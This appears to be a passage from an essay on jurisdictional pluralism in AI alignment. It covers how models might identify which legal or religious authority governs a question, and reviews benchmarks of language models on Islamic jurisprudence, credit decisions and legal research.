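If evidence settles the question, the model stops at the first step and gives everyone the same answer. The last step limits what a model helps people do more than what it tells them. For example, if a father asks whether his tradition lets him choose his daughter's husband, a model can report what the tradition's jurists teach, but it should refuse to help him force her to accept.

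Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could identify the connecting factor from the user's location, account details or a contract that names the applicable law. It could then consult a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's rules. The system can still easily make mistakes. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark covering China, Canada and Germany, bases its wrong answers on four types: confusing jurisdictions, swapping their rules, overgeneralising and citing the wrong law.

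### Who chooses the authority?

Somebody has to decide that a flat's location determines which tenancy law applies. Each candidate Kolt and colleagues list has a drawback. Legislators in several countries may claim authority over the same conversation. Courts usually act only after something has gone wrong. Users can pick whichever authority gives the answer they want. Developers can set one rule for everybody in advance, but the public did not choose them.

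Judges have an easier starting point because every court belongs to a jurisdiction. A New York judge, for example, uses New York's choice-of-law rules to decide whether Ontario's law applies. A chatbot serves people in many countries and has no home jurisdiction, so its developer chooses which rules it starts from, often without announcing the choice.

In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes first-order choices about what counts as a value and how to measure it from second-order choices about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process. In a talk the same year, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, she argued that developers usually make their first-order choices on unstated assumptions about legitimacy.

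The rule that a believer's school governs questions of worship is a first-order choice. The second-order question is whether a company was entitled to adopt that rule for millions of believers, and a model could follow all six steps perfectly without answering it. Kasirzadeh proposes that developers publish "value cards" based on the parts of her framework. A card would give people something to challenge, but publishing a choice does not make it legitimate. She also denies that pluralism has one correct implementation. That applies to this procedure too, since someone who puts individual conscience above every institution has a good reason to reject all of it.

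### A patchwork of local rules

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument for local rules in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …*. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they picture society as a patchwork of communities with different norms, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People can accept a judge's ruling they think is wrong if they accept the process behind it.

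They derive four design principles from this:

- **Contextual grounding:** models receive information about the setting they work in.
- **Community customisation:** communities shape the norms of the models they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** models keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority over how models behave.

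The provider of a general model could maintain basic safety limits while others adapt copies for particular settings. Singapore's Islamic council, for instance, could run a chatbot that follows its own fatwas. A user's choice of that chatbot would be the connecting factor, so the chatbot would not need to ask which school the user follows. But whoever adapted the copy would gain power over group members who disagree, which is Shachar's worry about self-governing groups.

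Leibo and colleagues extend their doubts about convergence to facts, which they see as depending on each culture's standards of evidence. This part of the argument needs a limit, because if communities could customise facts, a church could have its chatbot deny evolution. However, the researchers still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and the first step of the procedure requires only this distinction.

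They also put great weight on preventing destabilising conflict. A model designed mainly to prevent such conflict might favour whichever side threatens the most trouble, so the common minimum has to cover people whose mistreatment would cause no unrest.

### Rules, cases and agreement without shared reasons

Even after a model has selected the right authority, the wording of a rule may not settle the case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains this using legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars but is less clear about bicycles, pushchairs or an ambulance on its way to a patient. Hart thought that words have a settled core of meaning and a disputed fringe. At the fringe, judges have to use discretion, guided by things like the rule's purpose. Their decisions become precedents, and as these accumulate,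 people can predict how courts will treat the next case.

A model that follows a country's law or a school's doctrine therefore needs decided cases as well as rules. Hart's account also suggests that the model should stop short of deciding a case that falls at the fringe of a rule and that no jurist has ruled on. It can set out the arguments, but it should say that the question is open and send the user to someone entitled to decide. A chatbot does not hold a judge's office, even if, as Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models already act like judges because they interpret language and decide between courses of action.

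Caputo also draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who puts cases ahead of general principles. Sunstein observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about why, which he called "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, a Hanbali and a Maliki would both say that a man with a high fever does nothing wrong by praying alone at home. The Hanbali would say this because illness lifts the duty to join the congregation, and the Maliki because joining was never a strict duty. They agree on the answer, so a model can reassure the man without knowing which school he follows.

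Caputo suggests collecting agreements like this from the public. When someone endorses a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of the principle in use, and the person would mark those that match what they meant. Researchers would then look for cases that people with different principles decide the same way. The idea is a response to Anthropic's Collective Constitution project, which chose principles for a model by majority vote even when substantial minorities disagreed. Caputo did not test the idea, and he warns that a language model may generate mostly typical examples, which would leave unusual cases unexplored.

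Sunstein looks for a single outcome that people can share for different reasons, while dividing authority allows different outcomes and requires agreement only on who decides. If the man is healthy, the Hanbali and the Maliki disagree about the outcome itself, so the model's answer has to depend on which school he follows. It makes sense for a model to look for a shared outcome first, because that often avoids the need to ask the user anything personal.

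### Can models follow someone else's policy?

The fourth step assumes that a model can apply an authority's rules in the way the authority does. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested a version of this with organisations. From an organisation's past decisions, they estimated how strongly each fact about a case had pushed it towards one outcome. They did the same for language models deciding the same cases, and compared the two sets of weights by their cosine similarity:

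cos θ = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ × ‖β_model‖)

A score of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed. Suppose a bank gives a weight of 0.8 to savings and 0.6 to a steady job. A model with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.96. A model with weights of 0.6 and −0.8, which counts a steady job against the applicant, scores 0.

The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. The researchers described each case with 45 yes-or-no features, on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer, and gave the cases to ten models. Without guidance, the models' similarity to the court in how they weighed the facts ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models with higher similarity also reached the court's decisions more often (correlation 0.85).

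The researchers then told the models which features the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. Only three of the ten models improved by a statistically significant amount, partly because the best ones had little room to improve.

The second test used a well-known German dataset on consumer credit. Five models judged the applicants, and the comparison covered 600 cases, half of them good risks and half bad.

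| Model | Similarity to the bank | Accuracy | Applicants rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini differ by only about four points in accuracy, but one approves about one applicant in 18 and the other approves two in three, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

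Still, tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy on these cases, and a simple statistical model fitted to the bank's records reached 71.5%. The result shows that models that fail at a task can do so in very different ways. It doesn't show that accuracy would hide such a gap between two competent models, and in the court cases accuracy was a fairly good guide. The credit data may also be a poor record of a bank's policy. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the dataset's origins in 2019 and reported that its labels show whether borrowers kept to their contracts. If so, the weights describe who repaid rather than how the bank decided.

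When Weller and Barkett told the models the bank's weights, the models relied more on ordinary signs of risk. The average share of weight on the applicant's current account, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But their reliance on sex and marital status stayed at about half the bank's level, and four of the five models relied less on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Training may have taught the models not to discriminate, in which case their developers had imposed a minimum standard that the bank did not choose. However, Weller and Barkett could not rule out that the models were just bad at adopting a policy.

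Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although the fact had little effect on its decisions. A model could similarly name the Hanbali school but base its answer on something else. Checking the fifth step therefore means changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the answer changes as the school's rules require.

The answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three dilemmas designed so that either choice was defensible, including whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's permission. Rewording a dilemma changed how often a model chose a given option by up to 99 percentage points. A clear rule should produce steadier answers, but where it is unclear whether a rule applies, two people with the same problem could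 get opposite advice because they phrased it differently.

### When the user states no affiliation

Many people ask about their rights without saying where they live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested how seven models respond in that case, using 60 legal and administrative topics in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions. All 2,520 responses were classified by hand. When the instructions required a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. Without that requirement, they more often compared countries or kept to general principles, at least in English. The prompts were bare phrases such as "legal protections against discrimination", so the rates for real questions may differ.

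The paper recommends that models ask for the location or state which country the answer covers. Getting the right law is worth the small inconvenience of asking, and naming a country usually reveals little about a person.

Religion is more sensitive. EU data protection law treats religious belief as a special category of data, which companies may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In Pakistan, members of the Ahmadi movement commit a crime if they call themselves Muslims, so an honest answer to "Which community do you belong to?" could put someone in danger.

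A model could instead infer membership from a name, language or location. This spares the user a question but makes the privacy problem worse, because the company may then hold a guess about the user's religion that the user never agreed to and may be unable to correct. Guessing also relies on stereotypes. A person with a Muslim name may be an atheist or a student writing an essay.

Even a guess that is usually right harms minorities. If 90% of the Muslims in a country are Shafi'i and a model treats every Muslim there as Shafi'i, it will be wrong about the same 10% every time. Hanbalis there would get the Shafi'i ruling even if the developer had carefully preserved the Hanbali one in training.

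Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that contextual grounding depends on personal data. They follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who judges privacy by whether information is shared in a way that suits the context. On this view, a man who names his school to get a ruling has not agreed to share it with advertisers. The researchers suggest safeguards such as processing the data on the user's device.

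A model can reduce the problem by asking only when the possible authorities would give different answers, and only for the fact that determines which authority applies. It doesn't need to ask about congregational prayer, because there are only three rulings. It can list them by school, and the user can find the right one without disclosing their school. For a question about employment law, the model has to ask which country's law applies because it can't list them all.

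### When one person answers to two authorities

Sometimes two authorities govern different parts of what sounds like one question. A Catholic in Ireland with a civil divorce might ask, "Am I free to marry again?" Under Irish law the answer is yes, but under Catholic law it is no while the first spouse is alive, unless the Church finds that the first marriage was invalid or dissolves it. The model should give both answers and say what each one governs, because the user may need the first for the registry office and the second for the parish.

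A model can't simply apply the governing authority's rules when two authorities govern the same act. Suppose a woman grew up in a Shafi'i family, married into a Hanafi one and now asks whether touching her husband means she must wash again before prayer. The Shafi'i answer is yes and the Hanafi answer is no. A model can ask which school she follows when she prays. If she isn't sure, it can give both rulings, add that washing again satisfies both, and suggest that she ask a teacher she trusts, but it has no authority to choose a school for her. Once she chooses, it should apply that school's rules to the whole prayer, since a prayer that mixes the two schools' rules might not satisfy either.

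### When two communities are in dispute

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. If the baker and the couple each ask a model whether the refusal is allowed, and it answers each by the norms of their own community, it will tell both that they are right. The model needs an authority that covers them both, normally the law where the shop is.

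That law can be narrower than either side expects. In 2018 the highest courts of the United States and the United Kingdom each ruled in favour of a bakery. The American court found that state officials had shown hostility to the baker's religion. The British court found that a Belfast bakery had objected to a slogan supporting gay marriage, not to the customer. Neither decision gave shops a general right to turn gay customers away.

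Developers can test for fairness here by describing the same dispute to the model from each side. The model should give both sides the same account of the law, though its practical advice may differ.

### When a state claims a moral question

Dozens of countries punish sex between men. Suppose a user in one of them asks a model, "Is it wrong to be gay?" His country's law applies to him and determines what the police and courts can do, but it doesn't settle whether being gay is wrong. The model should describe the legal danger accurately, because a mistake could send him to prison. It should treat the rest as a moral question.

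The conflict is sharper if an official asks the model to help enforce the law. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a minimum standard for AI systems, but an unjust law can't serve as that minimum. They say a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about other laws, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. They also warn that systems free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law.

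They mention international human rights law as one fallback. It would help in this case, since the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a ban on sex between men in *Dudgeon*, but many of the governments that punish it are outside the court's jurisdiction and reject its view. A developer that adopts this minimum is taking a side and should say so. It can keep the commitment narrow by having the model describe the ban accurately to anyone who asks but refuse to help identify or punish people under it. If a government makes that refusal illegal, the developer will have to decide whether to offer the model in that country.

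## What do current models do when recognised authorities conflict?

A model can apply the right authority's rules only if it has learned them and can distinguish them from other authorities' rules. Islamic law is well suited to testing this because jurists of each school wrote down their rulings, so a tester can check a model's answers against them.

Muslims normally pray over a dead person's body before burial. Can a congregation also hold the funeral prayer for someone who died far away? Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes, because the Prophet did so for the ruler of Abyssinia. Hanafis and Malikis say no, because they consider that prayer a special privilege of the Prophet. A model can get this wrong in three ways:

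- **Not knowing a position:** it can't say what Malikis teach, or it makes something up.
- **Attributing a position to the wrong school:** it says that Malikis allow the prayer.
- **Silently choosing one:** it says "Yes, you can", which is right for two schools, and doesn't mention the other two.

Any of these could mislead a Maliki. Better training data or access to the right books should help with the first two. The third can happen even if a model can describe all four schools' positions without error.

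### Knowing what a school teaches

The funeral question comes from FiqhQA, a dataset that Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, built from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. It has 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in both English and Arabic, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The researchers told six models which school to follow and compared their answers with the reference. The table shows the three best models. The remaining answers were partly correct.

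| Model | English: fully correct | English: wrong | Arabic: fully correct | Arabic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar (an Arabic-English model) | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |

GPT-4o also drafted the question-answer pairs, which people then checked, and it judged all the answers, including its own. Its judgments agreed with human annotators' reasonably well in English and less well in Arabic.

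The models' accuracy varied across the four schools. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of questions about Hanafi rulings but only 37% of those about Maliki rulings. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web has more Hanafi material. Part of the gap may come from the dataset, since the team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries. But the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Fanar did no better on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. A model with this gap would serve a Maliki worse than a Hanafi even if its developer had treated the schools identically.

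The researchers also tested whether three models would admit ignorance on a tenth of the questions. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, adding that a mistake would send them to jail. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the time and got about 1% wrong. In English it declined 20% of the time and got 40% wrong, while GPT-4o never declined and got about 45% wrong. A harsher warning made GPT-4o decline more often, but it still got 30% wrong in Arabic.

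These percentages are rough because they are based on only 48 responses per model in each language, but they suggest that a model's caution depends heavily on the language of the question. Gemini was so cautious in Arabic that it answered only about five of the 48 questions. The encyclopedia gives each school's ruling on all 48, so "I don't know" reflects the model's ignorance and doesn't help the user understand the disagreement.

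Newer models answer many more questions about Islamic law correctly. In early 2026, Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models using an encyclopedia that Al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned on the four Sunni schools of law. On the 3,200 jurisprudence questions with a right answer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89%, GPT-5.2 86% and the older GPT-3.5-turbo 45%.

These were multiple-choice questions in Arabic, and recognising a ruling is easier than producing one. GPT-4o scored 78.5% on them but was fully correct on only 28% of FiqhQA's Arabic questions. The questions and scoring also differ, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the format. Still, a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model will state a school's ruling correctly when a user asks for it.

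### Putting a ruling in the right school

Abdelaal and colleagues asked for a named school's ruling in 820 of their questions. The wrong options were often other schools' rulings, and models repeatedly chose them. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87% and 92% on each of the four schools, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 70% and 79%. Claude's lower scores are surprising because it did very well on the Quran and on reports about the Prophet. Evidently, a model can know a tradition's scriptures well without reliably knowing what its jurists concluded from them.

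Another 780 questions asked where the schools agree or differ. One, for instance, asked about the nature of their disagreement over shortened prayers for travellers. The top model scored 76.7%, its lowest result on any type of jurisprudence question. (A separate table gives a best score of 82.9% on cross-school questions, but the figures there are almost all multiples of 1/35, so they probably rest on only 35 questions.)

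The dataset had a few similar errors. Language models extracted the rulings from the encyclopedia. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar checked a sample of 213 questions and rejected three, two of them because they attributed a ruling to the wrong school.

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, examined attribution more closely. Their benchmark has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools: the four Sunni ones, two Shia ones (Twelver and Zaydi) and the extinct Zahiri school. Nine models answered in their own words, and another model, OpenAI's o3, compared the answers with references that a specialist in Islamic law had prepared. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-5 did best, with 68% correct. About 21% of its answers contained invented material.

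The most relevant questions ask whether a text's author mentions another jurist's opinion on a point and, if so, whose. GPT-5 answered 39 of these 83 questions correctly, the best result of any model. It got 12 wrong, declined one and was partly right on 31, adding something invented or misattributed in 22 of those. By contrast, it correctly named the school a book belongs to 92% of the time.

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can often tell that jurists disagree but then attribute the opinions to the wrong people. This error is harder to spot than plain ignorance, because an account that names two scholars on opposite sides of a question looks trustworthy, and only a reader who knows the texts would notice that the names are swapped.

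Users can introduce the mistake themselves. The researchers wrote 51 questions with a false assumption built in, including one that asked how a "major Maliki work" organises its legal principles, although the book is Hanafi. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false assumption in four cases, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in 44. A model that applies the law of whichever authority the user names needs to resist such assumptions, because people are often wrong about which authority said what.

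The benchmark provides much less evidence about how well models compare schools. Only five questions require a synthesis across schools, and the published example contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who both belong to the Hanafi school. GPT-5 answered one of the five correctly without examples in the prompt and three with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing a school without saying so

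Abdelaal and colleagues designed 800 questions to show which Sunni school a model favours when the question doesn't name one. Each question asks for the ruling on a topic and offers four unlabelled answers, one from each school. All four are correct, so a model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32% to 33% of the time. The researchers suggest that the Arabic models learned this from Gulf texts dominated by Hanafi law. That is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar mainly follow the Hanbali school and most of the other Gulf states have strong Maliki traditions.

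After correcting for testing 26 models, the researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference. But GPT-5.1's 35.6% share would easily pass the same test if it came from 800 questions, so either it came from far fewer or one of the reported results is mistaken. The study is better evidence that leanings vary between models than of which way any particular model leans.

A model that splits its answers evenly between the schools can still be unfair to the person asking. If the four schools give four different rulings, such a model gives a Maliki user his own school's ruling a quarter of the time. The count also treats every school's ruling as different, even when some schools agree. One of the questions is whether a woman who has been married before can marry again without a guardian. The Hanafi school considers the marriage valid, while the other three require a guardian.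 A model that chose each school equally often would therefore tell three in four women who asked that their marriage was invalid.

The test also required models to reply with a single letter, so they could not say that the schools differ. The results show which way a model leans when forced to choose, and it may behave better in an ordinary conversation. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the questions without answer options and count how often the model gives one ruling as if it were the only one.

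### What happens to a model that reports the dispute

Most tests compare an answer with one reference, which can lower a model's score for being informative. In FiqhQA, an answer gets the top score if it means the same as the reference and a middle score if it agrees only in part. If a model correctly gives the Maliki ruling on the funeral prayer and adds that Shafi'is and Hanbalis disagree, the judge may mark the answer as only partly correct. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that relevant extra information can lower a score, and that such answers arguably deserve full credit. A good mufti might well add the same remark, so some of the "partly correct" answers in their results may be underrated.

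Testers can avoid the problem by limiting a question to one authority. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* that legitimate disagreement makes scoring open-ended questions unstable unless testers fix the expected answer in advance. Their 3,465 questions cover seven fields of Islamic scholarship, and all six of their jurisprudence sources are by Shafi'i writers. This makes marking manageable, but a high jurisprudence score mostly shows that a model knows Shafi'i law.

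*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Arabic finance, scores disputed questions more generously, giving a model credit for any legitimate ruling. Its reference answers to these questions set out the valid alternatives. The benchmark includes 2,000 test questions based on fatwas about matters such as interest, insurance and zakat, the annual payment that Muslims owe on their wealth. The schools of Islamic law agree on about 74% of them. On 289 questions (14.4%), recognised schools reach materially different rulings, such as permitted and forbidden. Zakat accounts for 173 of these, largely because the schools calculate it differently.

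This protects a model that follows a different school from the examiner, but it does not reward a model for telling the user that there is a choice. Hanafis, for example, require zakat on the gold jewellery a woman wears, while the other three schools generally exempt it. If a model told a Hanafi woman "You owe nothing", the ruling would be legitimate, but she would underpay by her own school's standard.

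The published instructions for the judge, a language model, are also stricter than the policy. Under them, the judge gives up to four points out of ten for stating the same central ruling as the reference, and flags answers that avoid a clear ruling. None of the five scoring criteria gives credit for naming a school. How well a careful report of the dispute scores therefore depends on how fully the reference answer describes it. Eight of the 13 websites that supplied the fatwas are Saudi, so when a reference answer leaves out a dispute, it may well give the Hanbali ruling.

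Gemini 3 Flash averaged 9.2 out of 10 on the open-ended fatwa questions, and GPT-5 averaged 8.1. Most of the 2,000 questions involve no dispute, so a model could score well overall while handling the disputed ones badly.

The next table shows how much the marking rule matters, using four possible replies to the question of whether a congregation can hold a funeral prayer for someone who died far away. The first rule uses the Shafi'i ruling as its only reference, and the third is a stricter rule that none of these benchmarks uses.

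| Reply | Must match one reference ("yes") | Any legitimate ruling accepted | Must give both rulings and the right schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Full marks | Full marks | Part marks |
| "No." | No marks | Full marks | Part marks |
| "Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes. Hanafis and Malikis say no." | Part marks | Full marks | Full marks |
| "Hanafis and Malikis say yes. Shafi'is and Hanbalis say no." | Part marks | Full marks, if the judge checks only the rulings | No marks |

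Under the first rule, the best reply scores lower than a bare "yes" and no higher than the reply that swaps the schools. Training a model on these scores would teach it to pick one school's answer without saying so. The second rule removes the penalty but doesn't reward a better reply. Only the third rule sorts all four replies into useful groups, but it takes more work because someone has to record every school's position on every question.

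### Asking for the disagreement outright

Many classical Muslim jurists forbade most musical instruments, while others, including the Zahiri jurist Ibn Hazm, permitted them. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) covered music in a set of 50 open-ended questions for six AI systems. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom collected the answers under everyday conditions, and the researchers looked at accuracy, sources and the handling of disagreement.

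The systems were most reliable on subjects where scholars broadly agree, such as ethics and the meaning of Quranic passages, and did substantially worse on legal questions and topics where the schools differ. Answers often left out which scholar held a view, or gave incomplete references to reports about the Prophet. Participants in the two countries generally got the same message but different supporting sources, so two people checking the same claim could be sent to different texts. The researchers based their conclusions on the half of the question sets that had complete responses, about 25 questions.

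The music question was "Is music allowed in Islam? Explain different opinions." Because the user has already said that opinions differ and asked for them, the answers can reveal that a system doesn't know the positions or misattributes them, but will hardly ever show it choosing one side without mentioning the others.

"What breaks wudu?", from the same survey, is a better test of that because the question doesn't suggest that anyone disagrees. Wudu is the washing that Muslims do before prayer, and Hanafis and Shafi'is disagree about whether bleeding or touching one's wife cancels it. Someone who asks this probably wants a short list, and a model can easily give one that follows a single school or, worse, mixes several. Comparing a model's answers with and without "explain different opinions" in the question would show how much disagreement it can describe but leaves out unless asked.

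### Courts, doctors and other religions

US federal law has a close parallel, which lawyers call a circuit split. Each regional court of appeals interprets federal statutes for its own states, so the same act can be legal in Texas and illegal in California until the Supreme Court settles the matter. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools on several kinds of question, including some whose answers depend on the jurisdiction or the date. Elmahjub and colleagues report that, overall, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, Westlaw's tool 42%, and GPT-4 without a legal database 49%.

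These totals also cover questions on which all courts agree, so they don't show how well the tools handle splits. A dedicated test could look for the same three failures by checking whether the model knows each court's rule, assigns it to the right court, and asks where the user is before giving one answer. The last check matters most for people without a lawyer, who may not know that federal law can vary by region.

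Health is different because it involves both official bodies and personal values. In 2025, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues introduced VITAL, which contains about 13,100 value-laden situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions on health. They used it to test eight models on all three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe, and found that existing methods for pluralistic alignment did not accommodate diverse health beliefs well. Like the scores for coverage of public opinion, VITAL mainly measures how well models reflect what people think.

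A model could do well on VITAL and still mishandle conflicting guidelines. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women aged 40 to 74 have a mammogram every two years, whereas the American Cancer Society's guideline advised women aged 45 to 54 to have one every year. A woman of 50 who asks how often to go could get either answer. More frequent screening finds some cancers earlier but also causes more false alarms, so her values are relevant. She can't weigh these effects if the model gives her one body's advice as though doctors all agreed.

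In 2025 The Gospel Coalition, a US evangelical organisation, published an *AI Christian Benchmark* that graded seven models on the theological reliability of their answers to basic questions of faith. Grading against one standard is like testing a model on Shafi'i law alone. Testing whether a model keeps denominations apart would require questions on which they differ, such as whether a divorced person can remarry in church. Tests could also use disagreements within Judaism. Orthodox authorities forbid driving to synagogue on the Sabbath, but in 1950 the Conservative movement's law committee allowed it for people who live too far away to walk. As with the schools of Islamic law, the rulings are in print and a scholar from each movement could check the answers.

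### What developers tell their models

Developers publish rules about contested questions that would discourage models from silently choosing a side in some cases. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a model should describe the significant views on a topic fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, it should usually explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, though it should say plainly that things like slavery and genocide are wrong.

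Anthropic's January 2026 constitution compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant serving people with very different convictions. Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, and be able to put the case for a view in terms its holders would recognise. Anthropic adds that none of this excuses false balance when the evidence is clear.

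Both sets of rules work best for public controversies, such as abortion or gun control, and give less help with disputes between authorities. The phrase "in proportion to its support" doesn't specify whose support counts, and distributional pluralism has the same weakness. A model could give only a passing mention to a ruling that few Muslims follow, even if that ruling binds the user.

Anthropic's rule about withholding opinions has a different gap. A man who asks whether he must pray in congregation wants to know what his school requires, not what Claude thinks. The constitution allows a direct answer, since it says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers is not endorsing it. Claude can therefore say "According to the Hanbali school, yes" without breaking its rules on honesty or neutrality. But this permission doesn't settle which school Claude should use if the man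 hasn't named one, or what it should do if two authorities both claim authority over the question.

Both companies also let businesses that build on their models change many of the defaults, so a fatwa council or a hospital could build a chatbot that follows its own rulings or guidelines. People who use a general-purpose chatbot depend on the model's judgement about whether to ask them a question, list the rulings or pick one.

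Instructions about balance also can't correct a model's mistakes about who holds which view. A model could describe all four schools respectfully, give them equal space without taking sides, and still wrongly tell a Maliki that his school allows the funeral prayer for someone who died abroad.

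## Which approach suits which question, and what should the answer look like?

A model that attributes every ruling correctly still has to choose how to present a disagreement. The best choice depends on what the user wants to know, because each approach keeps something the others lose.

| | Overton | Distributional | Jurisdictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the model needs to know** | Every reasonable answer | How many people in a chosen population give each answer | Which authority governs the case, and its rules |
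| **What it preserves** | The range of views | How common each view is | The ruling that applies, with its exceptions |
| **What it loses** | How common each view is, and which one binds the user | Rare views, for anyone who asks only once, and which view is binding | Views from outside the authority, and dissent inside it unless the model adds it |
| **Who holds the deciding power** | Whoever decides which answers are reasonable | Whoever chooses the population | Whoever chooses the connecting factor, and then the authority |
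| **How to check success** | Ask people who hold each view if they feel represented, and look for invented views | Compare the model's shares with a survey | Ask an expert in that authority's rules to mark the answer, then change the facts and see if the answer changes correctly |

The last check needs care because an answer can change without improving. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may react to a label without moving closer to the views of the people the label describes. Suppose a model calls congregational prayer recommended in 70% of its replies, a duty of the community in 20%, and a duty of each man, which is the Hanbali ruling, in 10%. When a user says he is a Hanbali, the shares become 20%, 70% and 10%. Half the replies have changed, but the share giving the Hanbali ruling is still 10%, so the total variation distance from that ruling remains 0.9.

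### Where the tests are missing

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, all public by 14 October 2026. In 29 of them, they could identify both the kind of pluralism the researchers wanted and whose judgements the researchers used as a reference. Some works covered more than one combination, so the table has 38 entries.

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
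|---|---|---|---|
| **Overton** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Steerable** | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| **Distributional** | 3 | 10 | 5 |

All four Overton entries, including the studies behind OvertonBench, OP-GRPO and WildSCOPE, use a whole population, meaning one that is not divided into groups. It need not be worldwide. OvertonBench, for example, used only people in the United States and did not score separate groups.

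Others may have tried despite the zeros, because the other 41 works did not meet the review's conditions for the table and the search may have missed some. But Overton work is also scarce among the peer-reviewed papers, at 2 of 24 entries.

The range of views inside one religious tradition falls in this gap, because the followers of a school are a subgroup. Most Hanafi jurists call congregational prayer a confirmed sunna, but some call it a communal obligation. Suppose a reply attributes the first ruling to the Hanafis, the communal obligation to the Shafi'is and the individual obligation to the Hanbalis. It would score 3/3 on a test for Muslims as a whole because it contains all three rulings, but it leaves out one of the Hanafi school's two views. Only a test of the Hanafi school alone would detect that omission.

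Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that comes close to this. Researchers would put the same question to several well-sampled groups, collect a range of views and record which ones each group considers defensible. A view would earn no credit just because people associate it with a group. For a school of law, researchers would also have to ask its jurists.

The table has no row for jurisdictional pluralism. The closest is steerable pluralism, but every entry in the table had to use human judgements as its reference, so a test against a statute or a school's legal manuals would probably not have qualified.

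### Matching the approach to the question

If someone asks how common a view is, the answer should be distributional. A single reply should state the share of people who hold each view, the population surveyed and the date of the survey. Only someone simulating a survey needs replies that vary from one run to the next.

Advice is different because the person asking has to make the decision. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home. No authority governs the choice, and knowing what share of the public would do it helps her little. An Overton answer can set out what people who have chosen differently cared about and show where evidence settles part of the question. Many people want to make such decisions themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and many of them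 wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

When a user asks what a tradition or legal system requires, the answer should be jurisdictional, because the user has usually already accepted the authority and wants to know its ruling.

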